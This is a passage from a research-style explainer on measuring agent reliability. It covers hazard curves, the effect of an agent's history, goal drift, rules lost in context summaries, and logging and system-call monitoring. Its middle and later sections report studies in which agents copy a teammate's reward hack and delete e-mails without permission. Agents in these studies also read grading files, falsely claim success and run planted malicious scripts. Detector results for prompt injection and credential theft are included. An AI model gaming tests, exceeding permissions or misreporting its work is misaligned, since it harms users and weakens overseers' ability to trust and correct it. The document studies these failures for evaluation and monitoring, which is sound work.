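The parameter k describes the shape of the hazard within a single task, whereas κ and β describe the pooled curve. Zhao showed that a log-logistic curve with slope β can come from any k of at least β, given a suitable mixture of difficulties. For example, a curve with β = 0.8 can come from tasks whose hazards fall (k = 0.8), stay constant (k = 1) or rise (k = 2), and all three produce the same curve at every length. For a Weibull curve, k can be any value of at least κ.

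So although Ord's source found κ below 1 for every model, this gives only a lower limit for k. Better data would not help, because even a perfectly measured curve of either form is compatible with a rising hazard. In one of Zhao's simulations, every task had a constant hazard and only the difficulties varied, yet the Weibull fit gave κ = 0.53, which is lower than the 0.6 that changed Ord's mind. The same objection applies to OpenAI's 46% and 35%, since its longer research tasks may differ in kind from its shorter ones.

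### What repeated runs add

Running the agent several times on the same task provides the missing information, because the task's difficulty stays the same while the luck of the run changes. What matters is pass^2, which for a single task is p², the chance of two successes in two runs. Squaring the formula above doubles the exponent:

p² = exp(−2Z · (t/s)^k) = exp(−Z · (2^(1/k) · t/s)^k)

The right-hand side is the chance of one success on an equally difficult task that is 2^(1/k) times as long. The equality holds for every value of Z, so it also holds for the average over tasks. Therefore, on an axis where each unit is a doubling of length (log₂ t), the pass^2 curve is the single-run curve shifted by 1/k.

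In the example with the two half-lives, the chance of two successes on a one-hour task is the average of 0.500² and 0.926², or 55.4%. The table gives the same figure for a single run on a two-hour task. The task length has doubled once, so 1/k is 1 and the hazard is constant, which could not be seen in the pooled column. The method also distinguishes the three versions of the β = 0.8 curve. At the 50% horizon, the chance that two runs both succeed is 33% if k is 0.8, 36% if k is 1 and 43% if k is 2.

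Consistent outcomes across runs of the same task are therefore evidence of a rising hazard. If an agent almost always solves some tasks of a given length and almost never solves others, differences between tasks explain most of the pooled curve's gentle slope. On any one task, success must then drop steeply from near certainty to near zero as the length grows. The hazard rises in that case, because it is low at first and high once success starts to drop.

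Zhao applied this to METR's two public sets of runs, TH1.0 with 170 tasks and TH1.1 with 228, which share 155 tasks. An estimate of 1/k above 1 would mean a falling hazard. No model's 95% interval was entirely above 1 in any of the analyses that Zhao counts as formal evidence, and many were entirely below 1. The table shows how many were entirely below 1 among the models with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes.

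| Runs or tasks included | TH1.0 | TH1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks that people completed against the clock | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated human times | not possible | 0 of 6 |

The formula assumes that runs of the same task are independent, but runs launched together may share a server fault, for instance. Their outcomes would then agree for reasons unrelated to the task, which would make the hazard seem to rise. Comparing pairs of runs from different batches avoids this problem unless the fault persists across batches. For GPT-5 in TH1.0, these pairs gave an estimate of 0.30, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.54. For Claude Opus 4.6 in TH1.1, they gave 0.57, with an interval from 0.28 to 1.05, which just includes a constant hazard.

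The bottom two rows are the most worrying, because dropping tasks moves the estimates as well as widening the intervals. Across all the TH1.1 models that Zhao could analyse, the median of 1/k was 0.66 with every task included, 0.78 with only the timed tasks and 0.98 with only the estimated ones, though the three medians do not cover exactly the same models. Both subsets are closer to a constant hazard than the full set, so mixing the two kinds of task may have produced part of the effect. Zhao suggests this mixing and errors in the human times as possible explanations, but could not identify either as the cause.

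Several other assumptions cannot be checked with these data: that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks, that the pooled curve is log-logistic, and that METR did not rerun tasks in a way that depended on their results. Zhao can replace the Weibull form within a task with a weaker assumption, that the average hazard never rises with length. The pass^2 curve must then lie at least one doubling away from the single-run curve.

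The most important assumption is that a long task behaves like a short task that goes on for longer. METR observes one-hour and eight-hour tasks, which are different pieces of work, but never observes the first hour of an eight-hour task separately. If the assumption is false, k above 1 means only that a task's difficulty for the agent grows faster than the time people need for it. The chess analogy would then be more accurate than any explanation based on accumulating mistakes.

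Zhao's paper removes the main argument for a falling hazard. It also gives some evidence of a rising hazard for the five TH1.0 models, if one accepts the assumptions, but the TH1.1 result depends too heavily on human times to confirm this. To settle the question, researchers would need runs on the same task cut off at several lengths, or experiments that vary an agent's history directly.

### Steps instead of human minutes

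Everything so far measures progress in human time, which is fixed by the task before the agent starts, whereas the number of steps depends on the run. The two can differ widely, since an agent may write in one step a program that takes a person an afternoon, or spend 50 steps on a web form that a person fills in within minutes. A hazard per human minute describes how success differs between shorter and longer tasks, while a hazard per step describes when things go wrong in an actual run, which is closer to what the shop wants to know.

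To estimate how the risk of failure changes during a run, an analyst has to decide at which step each failure happened. In the refund run, the agent opened the wrong policy at step 2 and paid the wrong amount at step 5, and a grader would register the failure only after step 6. Each of these three points gives a different survival curve. An agent in trouble may also keep trying, which makes the run longer. Long runs can therefore fail more often even if their length didn't cause the failures.

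Some runs stop before anyone can see whether they would have failed, for example when the scaffold reaches its step limit. Statisticians call such runs censored and usually handle them with the Kaplan-Meier estimator, which calculates the failure rate at each step from only the runs still under way. Suppose ten runs start and two fail at step 3. Three more hit a spending limit at step 5, and one of the remaining five fails at step 7. The estimated chance of surviving past step 7 is 8/10 · 4/5 = 64%. Counting the three stopped runs as successes would give 70%, and leaving them out would give 57%. The estimator assumes that the stopped runs would have failed at the same rate as the runs that continued, which is doubtful if struggling agents are the ones that hit the spending limit.

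*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) applied survival analysis to 84,540 runs of up to 20 steps. It avoided the problem of deciding when a failure happened by using a version of the marshmallow test, in which children can eat one sweet now or wait for two. At each step the agent either waits or claims one point, which ends the run. An agent that waits through all 20 steps gets two points. The event is the claim, and runs without one are censored at step 20. Since all runs have the same limit, the Kaplan-Meier curve here is the share of agents still waiting at each step.

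In all, 17.6% of the agents claimed early. The hazard was 6.2% at the first step, and the totals imply an average of about 0.7% per step after that. The eight models differed a good deal, even on this one very simple task, so no single answer to whether risk rises or falls fits them all. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a low and nearly flat hazard, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek 3.1 tended to claim early, and Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had a second risky period late in the run.

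Bogdanov and colleagues also varied the instructions. Some agents had to play a child or an elderly person, some had a craving for marshmallows, and some could see what other agents did. To separate these influences from the effect of time, they used a discrete-time hazard model, a logistic regression with one row of data for every step of every run:

log(h(t)/(1 − h(t))) = α_t + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

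Here h(t) is the hazard at step t, each x records one experimental condition, and each β is the effect of that condition. The term α_t gives every step its own baseline, so the model does not force the hazard to rise or fall. Playing a child multiplied the odds of claiming by 8.65 compared with playing an adult, which would raise a hazard of 0.5% to about 4%. Seeing the other agents' choices made practically no difference.

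Claiming a point is a permitted choice, not an error, and these models are small or older, so the percentages are weak evidence about agents that repair software or pay refunds. The frailty problem also applies here. The survival curves for each model pool all the roles, and agents playing children drop out much sooner than agents playing adults, so part of the early spike and the quiet stretch after it may reflect which agents remain. This is easier to fix than with METR's tasks, because agents with the same model, role and instructions start from the same prompt. A curve for one such group would contain only the differences in difficulty that arise during the run.

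## How an agent's own history changes what it does next

A hazard curve can show that an agent fails more often late in a run, but not whether its earlier actions caused those failures. To find that out, researchers have to change the earlier part of the run and keep everything else the same.

The model doesn't change during a run, so earlier steps can affect a later one only through the prompt or through changes the agent made to the world, such as an edited file or a payment. If the refund agent went on to handle a second late delivery in the same run, its prompt would contain both the outdated policy and a finished example of a 20% refund. Models are good at picking up patterns from examples in the prompt, and they can pick up bad patterns too.

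As a run goes on, the prompt gets longer, the agent's errors pile up in it, and the agent may come across goals that compete with its instructions. If the scaffold compacts the history, it also loses some of it. All four changes tend to come late, so comparing early steps with late ones cannot separate their effects.

Such a comparison also misleads if the late steps are harder. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, process a ledger of 400 records, one per step. The model numbered each record, copied its code, added two integers and flagged any code it had seen before. The hazard of an error in flagging repeats rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% after it. But repeats of records from 150 or 300 steps back can occur only late in the run. On repeats from 5 or 40 steps back, the model missed 7 of 120 in the first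 half and 4 of 100 in the second, so it had not got worse at the same task. It raised 1 false alarm in the first half and 39 in the second, but by then it had also seen many more codes.

### Length and earlier errors

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) used a very easy task to separate the effect of length from the effect of errors. The prompt contains a dictionary of common five-letter words, each assigned a number between −99 and 99. At each step the model receives one word and adds its number to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested, made a mistake within 15 steps in more than half of its runs.

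The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at step 100. They kept the task, the format and the number of steps the same. A model got credit for adding correctly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues varied the share of wrong answers in a model's history and measured its accuracy at step 100. Even when the history was entirely correct, accuracy was below its starting level, which suggests that length itself reduces accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers grew. The researchers call this self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its prompt contains its earlier ones. Because they chose the errors themselves, the experiment shows that errors in the history cause this further decline. Models with more than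 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, largely overcame the length effect up to 100 steps but still showed self-conditioning.

In this task, the number of steps and the length of the prompt still grow together. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) describes a design that would separate them by keeping the number of operations fixed and either shortening the history or giving the agent all the operations in a single turn.

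Thinking models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did much better. The accuracy of the Qwen3 thinking models at step 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers, which may be why the errors did not lower accuracy.

Later work shows that this good news has limits. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 reasoning models on problems given either alone or with failed attempts by other models, which they were told to check first. On ten problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, one failed attempt cut GPT-OSS-20B's success rate from 52% to 18%, while GPT-5 stayed at about 88%. On 13 problems from 2025, GPT-5 fell from 87.5% to 82%. Telling models that the attempt was wrong did not restore their accuracy on most benchmarks. The longer prompt does not explain the drop, because adding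 correct attempts generally helped. A failed attempt at the same problem is probably harder to ignore than an old sum that the model can recompute.

Models also tend to repeat the particular mistake they have read. When seven open-weight models took a multiple-choice test in *Pigeonholing* (2026), more than 75% of their wrong choices matched an error already in the conversation. Some of these matches are due to chance, since each question has only a few wrong options.

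An error can also carry forward without making new errors more likely. Serval changed one number in the ledger history, raising the model's own count by 10 at about step 100. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. When a reminder of the true count came before each later message, all 20 runs returned to the true count within two steps. In another experiment, the counter failed in all 20 runs when a block of irrelevant text came before each step, and in none without that text. Copying and adding suffered little if at all. Irrelevant text can therefore break one part of a task and leave another nearly intact, so it is too coarse to say that long prompts make models worse.

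Evidence from realistic tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20%, 33% and 48% of them resembled self-conditioning. In one example, an agent kept rewording a useless search. They did not alter these runs, so the agents may have repeated themselves because the tasks were hard.

### Why deleting an error can backfire

If errors in the prompt lead to more errors, a scaffold might try to remove them. This would help in the running-sum task, because the errors exist only in the history. An agent that uses tools also leaves errors in its environment, and editing the prompt does not undo those.

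Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, froze 319 runs in which an agent had entered a wrong value in a planning grid, such as the wrong meal in a weekly plan. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then continued each run from the same grid but with different histories. With the original history, the models got 50% of the next few outstanding entries right. Adding a truthful note that pointed out the error and gave the correct value raised this to 66%, while a neutral note of the same length gave 51%. When the researchers instead rewrote the history to show the agent entering the correct value, the figure fell to 44%.

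Only the history differed, so it caused these changes. It is less clear why the rewritten history did harm. A model has no reason to revisit an entry that looks finished, but most of the loss was in other entries, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for that. The note also appeared as a user's message and the rewritten value as the agent's own action, so whether each was true may not be the only thing that mattered.

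They also did the reverse, keeping the history fixed and changing the contents of a database. When a change was missing from the database, agents completed 28% of tasks if the tool had reported success and 45% if it had reported failure. When the change was there, they completed 49% after a report of success and 38% after a report of failure. A false report of failure can also lead an agent to repeat a step, which could mean refunding a customer twice. Where the step had added a row to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of continuations after a false error message, compared with 4% after a true confirmation.

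### Goal drift, and drift taken over from another agent

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from its instructed goal over time. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) studied it in a trading simulation with older models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The agent manages a fund and has to either maximise profits or minimise emissions, and each stock serves one of these goals. In some runs, the agent received e-mails and news articles promoting the other goal. In others, it first had to pursue the other goal for a while and then switch back on its own. The drift score measures how much less of its budget the agent puts into the right stocks than an undisturbed agent does. If the undisturbed agent invests 80% correctly and the tested agent 60%, the score is 0.2.

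All four models drifted to some extent. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a detour of only 16 steps. Longer detours led to more drift, but they add both text and examples of pursuing the wrong goal, and either could cause the drift. To separate the two, Arike and colleagues replaced the detour with one token repeated to the same total length, and drift was mostly much lower. When they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. Together, these results suggest that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour and that distance from the instruction matters less. They call the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. Also, an agent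 that copies the nonsense can't trade, and failing to trade counts as maximum drift.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the simulation with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. E-mails and news alone no longer had any real effect over 30 steps. The researchers then had the same models continue, for ten more steps, a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. The thinking versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently in every version of the takeover.

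The models had the same goal and faced the same kind of pressure as before, so what they inherited made the difference. But they inherited GPT-4o mini's portfolio as well as its text, and the score in this study covers everything the fund holds. In one version, several models were scored as drifting because they kept the wrong stocks, even though they put new money into the right ones. To measure the effect of the text alone, a test would have to keep the portfolio the same and change the history, as in the planning-grid experiment. The effect also depends on the task, since most models recovered from the same kind of takeover in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put a queue of patients in order.

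### Rules that a summary leaves out

An agent can also break a rule because the rule is no longer in the prompt. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models a rule, such as never e-mailing anyone outside the company, then other work, and then a request that would break the rule. No model complied when the full history was in the prompt. When a summary replaced the history, the models complied in 30% of cases, compared with 47% when they had never received a rule.

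A further test on one of the models, GLM-5.1, shows that the missing rule caused the violations, not the length of the history. The model never broke the rule with a long, unsummarised history. It broke the rule in 60% of cases with a summary that omitted it, and never when Chen put the rule back into that same summary. Chen deliberately kept the summaries very short, and across models, raising the limit from 15 to 300 words reduced violations from 28% to 7%.

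Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, had an agent suggest e-mails for deletion and told it not to act without permission. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before its context was summarised, but afterwards it deleted e-mails without permission in 30 of them. The summary may not have caused this, because the deletions also came later in the session and the user had sent a message telling the agent to carry on. A better comparison keeps the summary and mailbox the same but has the user repeat the rule, which reduced the number from 30 to 13. Losing the rule therefore explains much of the change but not all of it. The summarising methods in the study's larger tests kept an average of only 17% of such rules, while storing the rules separately from the summary preserved over 90%.

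Scores can hide this loss. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found that more frequent summaries barely affected the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on long programming and research tasks. The agents could check their progress by rereading their own files, but any rules they had been given existed only in the prompt. On a task with three rules against cheating, the first summary left out about one rule on average, and the tenth left out about two. In real coding sessions, summaries dropped 6% of the features users had asked for but 36% of their instructions on how to work.

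Salle and colleagues found that agents in their runs began cheating before the first summary, so losing the rules in a summary cannot have started it.

A bad summary can also make a run longer. *T1* (2026) describes a training campaign in which 98% of attempts at a full summary failed. Agents repeated work they had already finished, and the average run grew from 22 to 30 turns.

### Copying a teammate's cheat

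When agents share files, one agent's history includes what the others did. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, but honest agents could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. Working alone, 7% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated. In teams, each agent could open a file that showed its teammates' code and marked submissions that passed the tests as accepted. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat there, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

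These two figures exaggerate the effect because the teams produced the files themselves, and a problem that tempted one agent to cheat would probably tempt the next one too. In later experiments, Vaid wrote the files and changed one feature at a time. Including one accepted cheat raised cheating from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. So seeing the cheat does cause more cheating, but for Luna the increase is about 50 percentage points, not 90. Luna's high starting rate probably comes from a sentence explaining that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. That sentence by itself led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat.

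Agents respond to approval as well as to the example itself, since adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Even so, 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly all the cheats they saw. When Vaid presented the same accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents repeated it, almost as many as when it appeared to come from a teammate, which all 84 copied.

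Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty file to see whether the habit carries over. When the second problem came in the same conversation, 70% of agents cheated if they had seen an accepted cheat during the first problem, compared with 32% if they had not. Both groups had the same second problem, so the earlier part of the conversation made the difference. But many agents had also cheated on the first problem themselves, and the experiment does not separate the effect of their own cheating from that of the teammate's. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the gap shrank, with rates of 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, where nothing was marked as accepted, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

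Models also differ a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Most of the experiments used only GPT-5.6 Luna, and all used programming problems with a faulty test, so the percentages may not apply to other work.

### What single-turn tests miss

A single-turn test gives the model a short, clean prompt, so it measures only how the model behaves at the start of a run. If the chance of an error is the same at every step, as in Ord's half-life model, a model with 99% accuracy per step would complete about 69 steps without an error in half of its runs. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first step, but half of its runs contained an error within 15 steps, which corresponds to an average accuracy of about 95% or less per step. Someone who tested only the first step would have greatly overestimated how long it could keep going.

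Tests of obedience have the same weakness. All seven of Chen's models would have passed a test in which the rule was clearly visible. Menon and colleagues tested whether models keep to their original goal when a user contradicts it at the start. Qwen3-235B did better on this test than every model except the two from the GPT-5 family, but it readily adopted GPT-4o mini's drift.

A better test is to give the model the same task after several different histories of similar length. For the refund agent, a shop could present the same late-delivery complaint after a series of correct refunds, after a series of refunds at the outdated 20%, and after a summary that leaves out the rule on who must approve a payment.

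## What event logs record and what they leave out

To test an agent with different histories, a researcher has to know exactly which history the model received. The conversation on the user's screen doesn't show what the scaffold added to the prompt or what compaction removed.

For the experiment on election questions, Hagar used logging software that saved the complete context before each model call and the request as sent to the model's provider. It saved every tool definition, tool call and change to files in the agent's workspace. It also recorded which memories the scaffold selected and how the scaffold converted them to text and inserted them. Hagar could therefore check that a stored preference for a publisher had reached the agent.

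A log this full, with the grader's material added, could answer most of the factual questions about the refund run.

| Record | Question it can answer |
| --- | --- |
| Exact prompt at each model call | Did the model receive an expiry date along with the 20% rate? |
| Tool definitions | Did the agent have a way to search for a newer policy? |
| Tool calls and full results | Which version did it open, and how much did it pay? |
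| Memory reads and writes | Did a saved note send it to the old page? |
| Changes to files and databases | Did the €40 really leave the account? |
| Grader's input and decision | Did the grader have the current policy? |
| Versions and settings | Did two runs that differ use the same model, scaffold and prompt? |

Replaying a run takes more still, such as a copy of the files and databases as they stood at a given step.

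### Traces and spans

Most logging tools store a run as a trace, which is a tree of spans. A span represents one operation, with a start time, an end time and a status (*A^2E*, 2026). The top span covers the whole run, and the spans below it cover smaller operations such as model calls and tool calls. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) reports that a typical run has tens to a few hundred spans, with 64 in one representative case.

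OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, has conventions for AI agents that give each kind of span a fixed name and fixed fields. One program can then read the logs of many different agents. Under the April 2026 version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, part of the refund run might look like this, with invented times and token counts:

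| Span | Parent | Start | Length | Some of its fields |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `invoke_agent refund_agent` | none | 10:00:00 | 41 s | agent version, model requested |
| `execute_tool open_policy` | `invoke_agent` | 10:00:07 | 0.2 s | no error |
| `chat model-x` | `invoke_agent` | 10:00:08 | 3 s | model that replied, 1,900 tokens in, 35 tokens out, reason for stopping |

The entries show that the policy tool ran quickly and without an error, but not that the page was out of date or gave a rate of 20%. The model received the page's text in the messages of the `chat` span. OpenTelemetry makes it optional to record messages, standing instructions and tool definitions. Messages are likely to contain personal data, and tool definitions can be very long. Developers who record messages may shorten them.

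Some log formats store a substitute for the full text. The format in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) can store a short preview of the prompt and a hash, which is a fixed-length code computed from the prompt. An analyst can use the hash to check whether two runs had the same prompt, but cannot recover the prompt's text from it.

The status field can also mislead. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) points out that a successful response from a service is no evidence that its content was correct, and that spans don't record how fresh a memory is. An outdated memory read at step 3 may not cause a visible failure until step 18. Every span of the refund run could likewise have the status "no error" despite the mistake. The tree doesn't connect the mistake with its consequence either, because the policy lookup and the payment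 both sit directly under the run, and nothing shows that the payment used the lookup's result.

OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions*, which now have their own repository, are still in development, according to the software vendor TrueFoundry. What gets recorded by default also differs between companies. According to *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026), OpenAI's toolkit for building agents records model calls and tool calls unless a developer switches this off, while Amazon's needs an additional package to record more than a few default items.

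### Where the record comes from

An agent's own notes and final message are the least reliable record of what it did. The refund agent said its task was done. Shi and colleagues found that agents often claim improvements that their logged results don't support.

Most other records come from the scaffold. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes a typical method. Its software wraps each of the agent's functions and writes one record when the function starts and another when it finishes or fails. These records contain only summaries of the inputs and results, so the entry for step 2 might show that the function returned a text without including the text. A failure in the logging software never stops the agent, which suits a shop that needs its complaints answered, but it means an analyst can't take a missing record as proof that nothing happened.

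A tool or the service behind it can keep a record separate from the scaffold's. For example, the payment provider's log is better evidence that €40 left the account than the scaffold's note that the call succeeded. Developers can also route all calls through a gateway that records them. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, found that most logging methods work from inside the scaffold and that few combine inside and outside records. Outside records usually contain little about what the agent was doing at the time, so somebody has to match them to its steps. Records also have to be matched when several agents work together. In the system described in *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026), five agents each write their own log, and following one request means joining the logs of all the agents it reached.

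Anyone who can edit a log can change its record of what happened. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 71 works in *From Agent Traces to Trust* and found that few reported protecting logs against later changes.

### What system calls add

When an agent runs a script, the scaffold's log typically records the command and whatever the script printed, but not which files the script opened. The operating system can supply that information, because a program opens a file, starts another program or connects to another computer by sending the operating system a request called a system call.

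*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, October 2026) presents a tool that runs an agent in an isolated virtual machine and records the system calls and network traffic of the agent and every program it starts. In one run, the agent had to find the fabricated entries in a bibliography. The agent's own log shows a single action, code that looks up titles in Crossref, a database of publications. The system calls show that this code connected to Crossref 35 times to look up seven titles.

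Researchers gave an agent ordinary tasks together with files of guidance, which in 25 of 50 runs told it to run a malicious script. The agent did so in 18 runs. Fixed rules, such as one against reading private keys, raised an alert in 14 of those 18 runs and in none of the other 32. In the four missed runs, the script had added an outside address to a code repository's settings, and the agent could later have sent the code there. This raised no alert because the rules permit changes inside the agent's workspace and no data had left it yet.

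Bühler and colleagues also studied ordinary work, on 77 tasks with three models and three runs per task. In 88 combinations of task and model, all three runs passed the tests. Two of the researchers read the system-level reports for these combinations and found activity unrelated to the task in 16 of them (18.2%), some with more than one kind. In eight, the agent had used an online service that they considered irrelevant. In six, all with the same model, it had read the files used for grading, and in five it had explored its surroundings. The researchers also judged that in 15 of the 88 combinations (17%), the agent had reached the result without using the guidance supplied for the task.

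The 18.2% measures what the tests missed. It doesn't show how much an agent's own log would have missed, because that log may contain the same activity. The figure counts combinations rather than runs, and one run out of three was enough to flag a combination. Some of the flagged activity also looks harmless. In the bibliography task, for example, the system calls show the agent connecting to DuckDuckGo, a search engine the task had not mentioned. The agent's log records that it was trying a web search as a fallback because Crossref had returned only vague matches. When an agent's intention was unclear, the researchers also consulted its log.

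A second study, *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compared the two kinds of record directly. The researchers collected 4,047 runs, some with tampered tools, planted instructions or harmful requests from the user. For each run they kept the system calls, about 3,500 on average, and an agent-side record containing the transcript and the list of tools. They then gave ten detectors one record or both. The scores below are averages over the ten detectors. A score is the chance that a detector rates a random harmful run as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

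| Attack | Agent-side record | System calls | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A tool secretly copies credentials into a log | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
| Planted text in retrieved material changes what the agent writes | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |
| Manipulation of the agent's preferences | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.834 |

The first two rows are easy to explain, because the copying of credentials never appears in the transcript, and an agent makes much the same system calls whether it writes a manipulated sentence or an honest one. Using both records gave the best average on 11 of the 12 kinds of attack. The exact scores deserve some caution, because King and colleagues counted a run as harmful only if the attack's effect appeared in one of the two records, which favours whichever record they used to confirm the effect. The third row is also based on only 29 harmful runs.

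System calls would add little to the refund run. They would show connections to the shop's servers, which would look the same whether the policy said 10% or 20%. King and colleagues say that neither of their records captures changes to the content of a tool's answer. They can match every system call to the right run because each run has its own container, but the problem of matching it to a single tool call within the run is still unsolved.

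The extra recording seems to add little running time. Bühler and colleagues found no significant slowdown in 12 comparisons, although with ten runs per condition they could have detected only a large one.

### Gaps that remain

Some of an agent's effects occur in systems that nobody logs. In September 2026, OpenAI began disclosing cases in which its agents had acted against users' wishes, and Bühler and colleagues describe one. An agent that already had the correct data uploaded it to a public website just so it would have a web address to cite. A good log would record the upload but not who copied the data afterwards.

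Reasoning is often missing as well. Some providers return the model's reasoning in encrypted form, which leaves a log of actions without thoughts. Wang, Sun and colleagues describe a tool, Watson, that reconstructs likely reasoning from an agent's inputs and outputs. An analyst should label the result as an inference, since the agent never wrote it. (Whether reasoning that the agent did write reflects what drove its actions is a separate problem.)

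Text in a log may be shortened because it was cut before it reached the agent or because the logging software cut it afterwards. In the bibliography run, the output of the agent's first command was so long that the agent received only part of it. The agent noticed and listed the titles instead. A log with the same shortened text is accurate because it shows everything the model received. If only the logging software cuts the text, the model received more than the analyst can see, and the analyst may wrongly blame or excuse the agent for overlooking a line. The log should therefore record where the cut happened.

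Time stamps don't always show when events happened or in what order. If an agent requests a refund from a payment server whose clock runs two seconds behind the scaffold's, the combined log can place the refund before the request. Even on one computer, a time stamp may show when the logger wrote the entry rather than when the event happened.

The hardest omission to find in a log is a step that the agent never took, such as opening the current policy in the refund run. An analyst can find it only by comparing the log with a list of what should have happened. Bühler and colleagues make this comparison by calculating the share of each task's guidance files that the agent used. In the bibliography task, the agent used one of 14 files in two runs and two in the third. All three runs passed, so a low share isn't necessarily a fault. For the refund agent, the shop could list the current policy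 as required reading and check every run for it. A program can report a forbidden act as soon as it happens, but it has to wait until the run ends to confirm that a required act is missing.

### Reading logs at scale

Nobody can read 10,000 refund runs in full. If the log includes the inputs of tool calls, a text search for the address of the old policy finds every run in which the agent opened it, and a short program can list every refund above 10% of the price. Both methods are fast and exact, and neither needs a language model. They depend on a consistent format, which is one reason to use software that stores runs in a structured form. Hagar mentions Inspect, evaluation software developed by the UK's AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs, and the logging tool Langfuse. Wang, Sun and colleagues warn that records in the same format need not mean the same thing. For example, one scaffold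 may write "success" when a tool has run, while another does so only when the database has changed.

A search finds only what the analyst thought to look for. For vaguer questions, such as whether the agent misled a customer, analysts use language models to summarise or label runs. One tool in the survey summarises a run at three levels: the overall plan, the actions with their results, and the individual operations. In another method, one model picks out the relevant passages and another judges them.

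Model judges make many mistakes. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, about three in ten of the airline tasks that the judges flagged as faulty were sound. King and colleagues tested three Qwen models as judges on kinds of attack they had been given no examples of. With summaries of the system calls, the judges scored between 0.725 and 0.775. The best result that King and colleagues highlight for a judge with both records was 0.810. A judge with that score would rank about one in five pairs of runs the wrong way round. Adding labelled examples of other kinds of attack to the prompt raised the three judges' scores by 8 to 21 percentage points.

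Detectors trained on logs can also learn patterns specific to one scaffold. One of King and colleagues' detectors scored 0.874 on unfamiliar attacks when the agent ran in Claude Code, but 0.662 with a different model and scaffold. The researchers traced the drop to a count of temporary files. Claude Code creates such files in every run, while the other scaffold created none in 57% of its runs. Three other detectors transferred much better, so detectors are still worth pursuing, but each needs to be tested on the scaffold where it will be used.

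People therefore still have to check a sample, which should include runs that the model did not flag, to find out what it missed. The two readers in Bühler and colleagues' study agreed on 98.9% of the verdicts about unrelated activity and 97.7% of those about guidance. But they used the same reports and the same two summary figures as a guide, so their agreement doesn't establish whether a web search during a bibliography check should count as unrelated.

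All of these methods reduce the log before anyone judges it. Wang, Sun and colleagues conclude that reducing it too early can permanently remove evidence the analyst needs. They base this on a comparison of published methods, not an experiment, so they give no figure for how often it happens. Bühler and colleagues, for example, reduce each run to counts of the commands, files and hosts that the agent used. This works well for comparing runs. In 92.2% of comparisons, groups of three runs of the same task were more alike than groups that included another task. But the counts leave out the order of events, so they are the same whether an agent read the test files before or after writing its solution, even though only reading them before would have helped it cheat.

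If a shop saved space in the refund run's log by keeping errors and payments but dropping every successful lookup, it would lose step 2, where the agent opened the wrong policy. A shop can avoid this by keeping the full log for as long as it may need to investigate, and by linking every summary and label to the entries it came from.

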